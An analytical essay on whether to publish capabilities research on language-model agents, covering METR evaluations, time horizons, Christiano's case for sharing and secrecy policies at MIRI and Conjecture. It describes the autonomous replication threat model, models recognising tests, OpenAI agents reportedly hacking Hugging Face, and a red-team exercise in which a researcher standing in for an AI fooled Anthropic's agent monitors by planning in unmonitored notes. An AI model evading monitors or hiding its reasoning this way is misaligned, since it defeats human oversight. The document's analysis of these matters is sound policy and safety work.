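# Publishing or Withholding Capabilities Research on Language Model Agents

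## What agent research consists of, and how the dispute over publishing it began

A language model (LM) agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task of many steps, such as fixing a software fault or researching a company and writing to its staff. Capabilities research measures or increases what AI systems can do, and people in AI safety usually distinguish it from work on making those systems safe. Since 2023 they have disagreed over whether researchers should publish capabilities work on agents. Publication may help someone build a dangerous system sooner, but it may also show governments, outside scientists and the AI companies themselves what existing systems can do. Safety organisations do some of this research, because evaluators have to build a reasonably good agent before they can test whether an agent could do something harmful.

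### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, it produces a continuation. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns the continuations into useful answers, computer code or instructions to other software. But the output is still only text, so if the model writes a command to delete a file, the file is unaffected.

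An agent therefore needs a second piece of software that acts on the output. This is the scaffold, which some authors call a harness: the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around the model. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe a simple design. They built it in 2023 at ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now a separate organisation, METR. One of their illustrations is the task of summarising a file, info.txt. In outline, such a run goes like this:

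1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the available actions, for instance running a command on a computer or returning an answer.
2. The model produces a line or two of reasoning (the file's contents have to come first) and then an action, here a command that prints the file.
3. The scaffold picks the command out of the text and runs it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer.
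4. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the command and the printed contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model.
5. The model produces a summary, with an action that returns it as the answer, and the loop ends.

The reasoning in the second step is a chain of thought, text that the model writes before it answers or acts. A person can read it, along with each command, during the run. ARC Evals had a human overseer do this and check actions that would affect the outside world. A developer can also use end-to-end training, which trains a whole system on the outcome of its task without prescribing readable steps like these.

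Longer tasks use the same loop with more turns. One run by Kinniment and colleagues took more than a hundred actions. The scaffold's design starts to matter at that length because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Their simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions when the prompt grew too long and saved long outputs to a file. A more complex one let the agent hand a subtask to a copy of itself that started with an empty history.

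Many improvements are much smaller than that and take only a minute to make once someone has noticed the failure. GPT-4, the OpenAI model in three of their four agents, tried to use a file-summarising command on a web address, so the team added a sentence to the prompt saying that the command did not work on web addresses. In another case the model failed to print a variable whose value it needed, and the team added an instruction to print it.

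### What there is to publish

A researcher who has spent some months on agents has several kinds of material to publish. In rough order of direct use to someone building another agent, they are:

- Scores, meaning which tasks an agent completed and how often. A builder learns how good current agents are, and little about how to make a better one.
- Task suites, with their instructions, set-up and grading rules. A builder can measure changes against them and, where a computer can do the grading, train on them.
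- Descriptions of strengths and weaknesses. These tell a builder what to repair.
- Full transcripts of runs. A reader can find weaknesses in them that the researcher never wrote down, and can copy the prompts and command formats.
- Scaffold code, which a builder can run the same day.
- Training methods, meaning the data and procedures that change the model itself. Only someone who can train the model can use them, but for a model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download and run) that includes anyone with enough computing power.

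The order is not strict, since a large suite of automatically graded tasks could well be more useful to a company than another team's mediocre scaffold.

The first item is also hard to produce properly without the third. A score means little unless the evaluator has seriously tried elicitation, which is getting a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, scaffolding or light training. METR's guidelines on elicitation give three reasons: someone may steal a model and fine-tune it, users will try many approaches that the evaluator did not, and a developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails the test but keeps the ability.

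The procedure sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions or a refusal on ethical grounds, don't reflect underlying ability, so the evaluator repairs them or counts the run as a success. When a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the evaluator tries to fix the problem on a practice set of tasks and lets any remaining failures on the real test stand. Trade-offs fall in between, such as an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its allowance of text. METR offers all this as informed guesswork and had not fully tested it. But an evaluator who follows it ends up with a written account of why the agent failed on each imperfect run, sorted by ease of repair, which is close to a list of jobs for an engineer.

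An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates it by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve that relates those times to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses one half. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% horizon does not give its chance of success on any particular task. Agents have since exceeded the range METR can measure reliably, and in May 2026 it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

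A threat model is a specific account of who or what causes harm, and how. The one behind ARC Evals' work concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Kinniment and colleagues define as a system's ability to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change strategy when one fails. The system does not have to be able to steal its own weights, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be informative if a thief had already stolen them. A criminal using an agent to write fraudulent emails is a different threat model, and publication may affect it differently.

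An overhang is unused potential that would allow a fast jump in capability once someone exploits it. A hardware overhang consists of available computing power that nobody yet uses for larger training runs or more copies of a model. An agent overhang consists of many easy, undiscovered improvements in scaffolds and elicitation for existing models, such as the added sentence about web addresses. If publication uses up such improvements early, it speeds up agents now and may leave less room for a jump later. One of the main points in dispute is how far the second effect offsets the first.

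### The 2023 evaluation and its redactions

ARC Evals published its results in August 2023. Kinniment and colleagues had tested four agents, three using GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a student's university login through a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part, and the team kept the agents from sending any email). The team chose tasks it considered easier than autonomous replication, so that failure would be reassuring.

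The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing copy of the login page, and then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. Another agent had to make sure its own scaffold always restarted after a crash. It guessed wrongly where the scaffold was, then issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if it had been running on that machine.

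The team concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but did not extend that conclusion to agents of the near future. One reason was that scaffolding and prompting seemed to make a large difference to performance and might improve rapidly, since nobody had yet put much research effort into them. This bears directly on publication because ARC Evals was, in effect, describing an agent overhang while holding some of the notes that would help people use it up.

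It held back part of those notes. The published paper gives how many agents completed each task, the task specifications, a description of the loop, summaries of two runs and the two small prompt repairs described above. The team removed complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, hid the scaffold's exact syntax in the printed excerpts, and did not release the code. Researchers working on safety evaluations could ask for more, and ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. The redactions therefore most affected independent developers and the general public, since the companies with the most capable models could expect to see at least some of the missing material.

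ARC Evals held some material back, although it thought a more complete publication would probably have reduced risk overall and done relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities. It explained the decision in a separate statement, *Potential risks of publication and our response*. For the reasoning behind its view, it referred readers to an essay by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper. Its staff on average agreed with the essay, though less confidently than he did. ARC Evals also guessed that most of the relevant stakeholders would have approved of fuller publication. Their approval mattered because of a familiar worry that, if many groups hold the same risky information and each acts alone, the one most optimistic about the consequences will release it and so decide for all of them.

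Against this, some of the people who had reviewed a draft for risks of this kind had significant concerns about publishing more. ARC Evals cited that lack of consensus, the scarcity of public discussion and the early stage of its own analysis, and decided to "err on the side of caution for the time being". It reserved the right to publish the rest later. I would add, if the statement needed it, that

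​an organisation can lift a redaction whenever it likes, while nobody can recall a transcript.

ARC Evals had also acknowledged, in a notice titled *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, that publishing the full details of its methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. The committee was a group of advisers appointed by ARC Evals who could criticise the organisation in public but not overrule it.

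### Auto-GPT

By the time ARC Evals wrote its statement, a developer had already cited the risk tests of GPT-4 as an inspiration for an agent. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document on the model's risks, that described early tests by ARC Evals. Two days later Toran Bruce Richards, a developer based in Edinburgh according to Fortune (2023), announced a program that gave GPT-4 a goal and let it prompt itself. He soon renamed it Auto-GPT. In the announcement, reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, Richards credits another Twitter user and "the tests carried out during the #GPT4 Risk assessment" as inspirations. The code was public from the start. On 3 April it was the top trending project on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and by 12 April more than 33,000 users had bookmarked it there.

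ARC Evals confirmed the connection in a written exchange with Richards and reported it in a statement, adding that the possibility of advancing agents through such work was "not merely hypothetical". It argued in its defence that a similar project would probably have emerged soon anyway. It cited LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, whose developers had started independently and before ARC Evals published anything.

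This argument is about counterfactual delay, which is how much later others would have reached a result if nobody had published it. LangChain dates from October 2022, five months before GPT-4, so other people clearly had the parts. Its release is weaker evidence that someone would have assembled them into a self-prompting program and caught the public's attention in those same weeks. BabyAGI, which was much more similar to Auto-GPT, came out on 2 April, but Auto-GPT was already public by then, so BabyAGI's timing cannot show that the idea would have arrived without ARC Evals. The delay still seems most likely to have been short, because Richards named a second source for the idea.

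Richards had only a description of some of ARC Evals' tests to work from, without transcripts, code or a detailed list of weaknesses. According to the system card, GPT-4 had been ineffective at replicating on its own. The August redactions would not have prevented Auto-GPT, because they covered more technical material and left descriptions of this sort in place. It is also unclear how much dangerous capability Auto-GPT added. Kinniment and colleagues aimed for agents about as good as the publicly available ones, and theirs could do very little.

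### The positions today

Agents can now do far more, and evaluators depend more on the companies that build them. METR publishes its time-horizon estimates with the raw data and analysis code but keeps some of its tasks private. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) complains that evaluators such as METR must now justify in advance everything they want to make public. Also in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

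Supporters of sharing argue that knowing what agents can and cannot do reduces risk more than the resulting acceleration increases it, even when the shared knowledge includes some design details. Supporters of withholding argue that such knowledge mostly reaches people who will use it to build stronger agents, and that researchers should keep it private or share it only with a trusted few unless they have a strong reason to publish. Advocates of mutual disclosure want AI developers to open their research together, under rules that bind all of them and slow the race, so that no developer gains an advantage by keeping its work secret.

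## The case for sharing what is learned about agents

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, wrote an essay on the case for sharing what is learned about agents. ARC Evals had asked him to lay out his views and referred its readers to the essay, but he spoke only for himself. He did not think the essay was complete or convincing. He wanted to explain his case about as thoroughly as opponents of sharing had explained theirs, which he thought they had mostly not written down.

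He claims that sharing information about what existing AI systems can and cannot do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it also brings more investment into the field. He thinks this holds especially for LM agents. He focuses mainly on the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, because he had encountered the belief that measuring capabilities does harm mainly among people worried about takeover.

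### What Christiano would share

He lists four kinds of information:

- tasks and frameworks for evaluating agents;
- the results of evaluating particular agents;
- discussions of agents' strengths and weaknesses;
- details of agent design, including small improvements on the best existing designs, where these are hard to separate from the results.

The sentence about web addresses that ARC Evals added to its prompt, for example, meets the condition on the last item. It improved the agent slightly, but readers need to know about it to understand why the agent stopped failing, so Christiano would publish it. A much better scaffold does not meet the condition if its inventor could easily leave it out of a paper on test results. The list does not include methods for training the underlying model.

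Christiano thought that ARC Evals should eventually be considerably more liberal with the material it had held back.

He would not speed up agents on purpose. He tentatively guessed that better agent designs are good for safety on balance, but he would hesitate to act on that guess and strongly discouraged others from doing so. Capabilities researchers already look for these improvements, so a safety researcher who joins them adds little. On this view, a team may publish an improvement it finds while measuring an agent, but should not look for improvements in order to publish them. Outsiders will sometimes struggle to tell which a team has done, since proper elicitation means trying hard to make the agent better.

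### Two grounds for the same conclusion

In a reply to comments on the essay, Christiano gave two independent reasons to accept this kind of sharing and said that either is enough. The first is that public understanding of AI capabilities reduces risk by more than the resulting acceleration adds. The second is that progress on agents is roughly neutral or even good, so the acceleration does little harm. The essay opens with the second reason, but he conceded in the same exchange that the first was probably more important and should perhaps have come first.

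The second reason depends on two further claims: that agents working in readable steps are safer than the alternatives, and that faster progress now means slower progress later. Christiano calls the later slowdown clawback.

The two grounds are less independent than he suggests, because clawback appears in both. When he estimates the harm of sharing information about AI in general, he assumes that slower progress later will offset some of the acceleration. Someone who rejects clawback altogether can still accept the first ground, but should expect sharing to do more harm than he estimates.

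### How understanding would reduce risk

An AI company deciding how much to spend on security has to consider what a thief could do with its model, and it will probably spend too little if it underestimates the model. Christiano thinks underestimation is also one of the easiest ways for a careful company to fail. The company might trust a test because it believes the model can't tell tests from real use, or trust its safeguards because it believes the model can't get around them.

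Both beliefs have since become hard to defend without checking. Some of the most powerful models can recognise that they are being tested, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of safeguards in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model and trying to get past the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors that could also read those notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read. Anthropic learned of a weakness in its monitors,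 and the public learned how much monitoring currently depends on reading a model's reasoning.

Christiano expects governments to react to dangerous capabilities, and so to react late if they do not know about them. The exception is "warning shots", dramatic incidents such as an AI system taking over a data centre, which would get attention without help from evaluators. Without such an incident, he thinks information about capabilities would be an extremely important driver of policy, and would influence policy more than it influences investment or what researchers work on.

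He also argues that people can defend a reckless policy more easily while it is still respectable to believe that the systems are weak. Better evidence narrows the range of reasonable beliefs, and may lead more machine-learning researchers to take the risks seriously.

He thought all these effects would be largest in the few years after 2023, when most of the risk came from the possibility of surprise. Later, he thought, the dangers would probably be clear to everyone. That may not have happened yet, at least for AI's ability to speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

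Christiano argues that people with very different views of AI should accept this part of his case. Scientists generally presume that accurate information reduces risk unless someone gives a strong argument that it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI are very different from Christiano's, but in the catastrophes Yudkowsky describes, people wildly underestimate what a model can do. Christiano still expected Yudkowsky to oppose sharing. Someone can consistently believe both that underestimating models is dangerous and that publishing information will mostly help the people building them.

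### How large the benefit might be

Christiano believes that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent", though he notes that nobody has a good way to measure such an improvement. His "wild guess" is that, for machine learning in general, the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He favours sharing even more when the main downside is faster progress on agents.

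If better understanding cuts risk by 20%, the ratio implies that acceleration raises it by between 2% and 4%. These percentages describe the effects of a broad rise in society's understanding, to which any one paper contributes very little, so a researcher deciding whether to publish a single paper can really use only the ratio. The ratio must vary a great deal with what the paper contains. Legislators can learn something new from a table of scores, which gives engineers little to work with, but a debugged scaffold is useful mainly to engineers.

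He sees two ways in which sharing speeds up progress. People who had underestimated AI may invest more, and researchers who learn what is wrong with current systems may fix it. Apart from clawback, he gives several reasons for thinking that the total is small:

- Many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could, and were running short of computing power and trained scientists. Making a few more people enthusiastic adds less than proportionally. Policy, he thinks, is more sensitive to consensus and clarity.
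- People who work with language models all day already have a good feel for what the models can do. Written results mostly inform people who do not, and those who push progress hardest learn the least.
- Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and more efficient models, and had not depended much on researchers having a detailed picture of the models' limits.
- Progress depends on many things, including hardware, funding, talent and commercial demand, and most of them cannot have an enormous effect. When he adds up the effects that worried people attribute to each new idea, product or burst of publicity, they explain far more than all of the variation in the pace of progress.

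Much of the argument depends on the second reason. Of the material on his list, it is convincing for scores but less so for a detailed account of why an agent fails. A large company may already have such an account from its own use, but a small independent developer probably does not. The third reason reflects conditions in 2023, when work on agents had contributed little to the most capable systems, and it would weaken if scaffolds and elicitation came to matter more.

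Christiano also thinks the decision whether to publish should rest on a best estimate of the harms and benefits. He does not treat silence as the cautious default, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might itself lead to catastrophe.

### Who has used the measurements

METR, formerly ARC Evals, has since provided a fairly good test of the first argument. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it says it can stand behind. If Christiano is right, these numbers should have influenced governments and developers' precautions more than they influenced investment.

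#### Governments

In March 2025, METR described its forthcoming time-horizon research in advice to the US government on AI policy, and warned that fast, cheap agents could exclude people from critical decisions. Advocates then cited the published result. The Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* presents the finding that horizons were doubling about every seven months as a clear, intuitive measure that helps everyone understand the risks.

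According to its home page, METR belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, works with the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's open-source software for running evaluations. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a complaint that METR and similar organisations are struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for.

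But ties and requests do not show that a government did anything differently because of a published number. A rule that depended on a time horizon would be much stronger evidence, and METR mentions none on its home page or in its progress report.

METR's most prominent appearance before a legislature is also ambiguous evidence. On 30 September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is close to the warning shot for which Christiano made an exception. The Senate might have wanted to hear about it even if nobody had published a time horizon, though years of public work on agents presumably made METR an obvious organisation to ask.

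#### Developers' safety frameworks

Many developers have promised to take specific precautions if their models reach certain capabilities. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, points out in a call for proposals that such if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and warns that evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect. METR (2025) reports that it has helped companies develop their safety policies and contributed to a standard for what companies should disclose about their tests.

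A company could run all these evaluations in private, but publication lets outsiders check its conclusions. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. The review also cites METR's published time-horizon estimates, so outsiders can look up part of the evidence behind the criticism, though other evidence came from documents that Anthropic did not make public.

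The other example concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will consider the threshold crossed when capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR then published an investigation which found that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before, and that AI automation was probably most of the reason it was still so fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, compared the findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already.

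This is close to what Christiano hoped for, since someone without access to the confidential evidence could dispute a developer's account of its own position. But Cotra could not check how METR reached its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, and that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

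#### Investors and marketing

Of all these audiences, investors and companies have used the time-horizon chart most visibly. The Star describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, chief executives changing strategy because they believe AI may replace whole departments, and OpenAI and Anthropic trying to outdo each other's scores. Such competition is one of the worries of those who favour withholding. The Star also links the chart to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent on chips and data centres.

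Acceleration depends on the last link, which is weak. Companies were already spending billions on larger language models in 2023, nearly two years before METR published a time horizon. Investors may use the chart to justify decisions they would have made anyway, and Christiano's argument about diminishing returns suggests that much of its apparent effect on spending would be of this kind. Nobody has measured how much of the spending depends on the chart, so the acceleration could still be larger than he guessed.

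Still, he expected information about capabilities to matter more for policy than for investment, and so far its use by investors is easier to document than any change in policy. A ratio of 5 to 10 therefore looks generous for this measurement. The benefits could still exceed the harms, because the outside checks on Anthropic are valuable and a single strengthened precaution could outweigh a good deal of marketing.

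### Whether readers learned the right thing

Published results reduce risk in the way Christiano describes only if people understand them. Many people have misunderstood the time horizon. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff whom Thompson quotes, said that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways. METR has had to explain that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. METR's tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge could do in that time, and they are tidier than most paid work.

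Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph is poor because METR tests models on contrived tasks and takes its human completion times from a very small and biased sample. It warns that flawed research can easily win over experts when it seems rigorous and supports a story they already accept. If that is right, publication can make public understanding worse, which would count directly against the first ground.

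However, METR's openness has also made it easier to check how far the criticism is right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models were much less reliable than the trend. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test one remaining possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

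Other developers have begun to publish comparable figures from inside their companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the length of the real tasks their models complete. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was to be expected, because the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements and real work inside a company is messier than a test, but a gap this large matters to anyone who has been using the chart to predict when AI will do months of research on its own. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less and wants companies to compete to disclose the most.

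METR has also published results that made AI look worse. In its 2025 randomised trial, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. The Star reports that sceptics seized on the result, and that METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speedup of about 20%. METR's November 2026 update went beyond coding to tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

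Christiano wrote mostly about people underestimating AI, but these results correct overestimates and may discourage some investment. Publication therefore does not always accelerate the field, even through its effect on investment, which is what worries its critics.

### Accepting the first ground and doubting the second

Several people who commented on Christiano's essay agreed with him about public understanding but disagreed about agents. One was much less sure that faster progress on agents would be neutral, but accepted his main points about understanding and thought they justified substantial sharing of evaluation results. This commenter would be very careful with anything that might leak capabilities secrets. Another rejected the claim that better agents are good for safety, because they expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents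 hard to audit. This second commenter still guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

Someone with this combination of views has reason to publish tasks and scores much as Christiano would. They would find it harder to justify publishing design details, because they cannot treat faster progress on agents as harmless. They would consider how much each detail helps readers interpret the results, and might leave out a fix that Christiano would include.

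Another commenter noted that some safety researchers had seen programs like Auto-GPT coming, but that many others seemed to have been taken by surprise. The commenter worried that strict rules against spreading risky information could leave safety researchers behind again while capabilities researchers talk freely among themselves, but still favoured keeping most of these rules for now.

Christiano believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing, and said he would become more sceptical of it if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it. A survey soon afterwards gave this belief some support. A program officer at Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world, similar to ARC Evals' work. The officer asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on reducing AI risk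 whether this would do more good than harm, and told them it would probably bring superhuman AI sooner. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea, although 11 said they had felt torn at first.

The survey is only moderate evidence. The officer was married to Christiano, chose the respondents and told them which answer the officer favoured. The respondents were also not anonymous. Its questions covered measurement but did not separately cover publishing transcripts or scaffolds. One respondent who leaned positive about the proposal approved of fine-tuning runs that cost less than about a million dollars, but not of a five-million-dollar run to train frontier models on a wide variety of games.

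Another respondent, one of the four with no idea, thought evaluations might miss the real dangers and give a false sense of security. Even if evaluations worked, the respondent argued, nobody had a workable plan for what to do on learning that dangerous capabilities had arrived. This is a serious problem for the first ground, because Christiano's tens of percent depend on companies and governments acting on what they learn. The respondent did think evaluations could help if governments set hard limits on capabilities, since someone would then have to measure whether developers complied.

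## The case for withholding

Supporters of withholding start from the point that Christiano's argument depends on companies and governments acting on what they learn about agents, while the harm can occur if just a few engineers read a paper and build something better.

### Why silence might be the better default

One argument for withholding rests on two claims in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023): nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and rapid progress may set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they cannot trust. If both are right, publishing an improvement brings dangerous systems closer and leaves safety researchers less time to prepare.

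Publication may also help careless developers most. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that even if 90% of the groups trying to build human-level AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. They also compare a race among a few developers with one in which 20 are within three months of the leader. In the larger race, even careful developers feel pressure to cut back on safety, and open publication tends to add competitors.

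Publication is irreversible, so waiting to learn more can be valuable. Suppose a team thinks that releasing some transcripts is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. Releasing them now has an expected value of zero. If the team will know the answer in a year, and the delay shrinks the possible benefit to 6, waiting has an expected value of 3, because the team will publish only if the release would do good. The advantage disappears if the team learns nothing during the year or if someone else releases similar material. It also shrinks if the benefit fades quickly, and Christiano thought that information about capabilities would help most in the few years after 2023.

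Researchers are also poor at predicting what others will do with an idea. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) illustrates this with two pieces of mathematics. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the theory of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, which shows how large the rounding error could be. It does not make computers faster, so its inventor could have published it without speeding anything up. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Nate Soares, who published the update under his name, thought it very hard to know in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, so he wanted to delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

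Something similar has happened with Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which it publishes as safety work. A commenter on Anthropic's 2023 statement noted that a Stanford group had cited several of these results as motivation for Hyena, a model design meant to handle much longer texts with far less computation.

MIRI's argument applies better to some kinds of agent research than to others. A sentence added to a prompt has a small and obvious use, but a hundred pages of transcripts are harder to assess because another team may notice a pattern that the evaluators missed.

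One commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that safe designs, such as agents whose every step a person can read, would stay safe. Once an agent can compete with people in many kinds of work, the commenter argued, companies will face enormous economic pressure to improve it, and nothing obliges them to keep the readable steps. They could add a search for plans that succeed and train the underlying model on the results, which would destroy the safety benefit. Building a powerful agent is also simpler than building one that is both powerful and safe, so people who want only power would probably succeed first. On this view, a researcher can learn little about the consequences of publishing a design from how safe it is at the time.

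### Three policies of silence

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI adopted the policy partly because it feared helping capabilities research. It also wanted to make progress quickly, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time that its staff wanted to spend developing better ideas.

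The fear also did less obvious harm. Researchers said they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with a colleague first and worry about publication later. An evaluation team might benefit in the same way, because people can write down every weakness they find in an agent if they know their notes will stay private.

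Conjecture, an AI safety company, went into much more procedural detail. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of human-level AI, and sorts projects into three levels:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about the project.
- Private: named groups may know, such as the staff of another safety organisation.
- Public: anyone may know, and the company assumes it can never reverse the decision.

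At Conjecture, any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Private work can become public only if every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for the outside group. It even treated its interest in a published technique for faster training as hazardous information, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

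Conjecture kept its lists short because the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Any plan to share an agent's details with a "trusted few" carries the same risk, especially when each of the few is an organisation with hundreds of staff.

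In 2023 Anthropic generally did not publish work that improved AI systems' general capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress, but it did publish much of its safety research. It also held back the first version of Claude, which it had trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. It began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

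Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. When asked about this, an Anthropic employee said that the company considered no area automatically safe to publish, weighed each release separately, and had a formal review for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to detail what the company regarded as safe, so outsiders could not check how it applied the policy.

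### What became of the policies

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announces that the organisation's new top priority is public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It can pursue this goal without publishing technical results, but because it is trying to persuade governments, it has more reason than before to want good public evidence of what AI can do. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee confirmed that the organisation had adopted its closed-by-default stance for fear of accelerating progress. The employee thought readers were overestimating how much work MIRI had withheld for this reason, and said that this fear was not why it did not publish exhaustive lists of its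 outputs.

Conjecture later put a revised *Information Hazard Policy* on its website. It keeps the access lists and the coordinator who knows every secret, but identifies the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name. Critics had noted that the policy had no legal force, and that the company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had previously helped found an open-source AI group and could change his mind again.

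The change at Anthropic matters most for agents. In late 2024 the company released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and *Building Effective Agents*, a guide to common scaffold designs. OpenAI published its own practical guide in 2025. Anthropic's 2023 definition of capabilities research was broad enough to include such advice, although its examples were about training more efficient models and improving learning algorithms. Both companies sell access to models, so they profit when customers build better agents. A safety organisation that keeps a routine scaffold fix to itself is therefore withholding the kind of help that the leading developers now publish for free.

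### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful organisations will sometimes disagree about a particular release, and any one of them can settle the matter for all by publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked when the staff of a magazine, the Progressive, pieced the mechanism together and published it in the late 1970s. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

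Suppose five groups have each found roughly the same way to improve an agent, and all of them want what is best for the world. Publishing would do harm, with a value of −1, but each group estimates this value with some error. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The average, −0.94, is close to the true value, and the four groups with negative estimates withhold the work. The fifth group publishes, which makes the improvement available to everyone.

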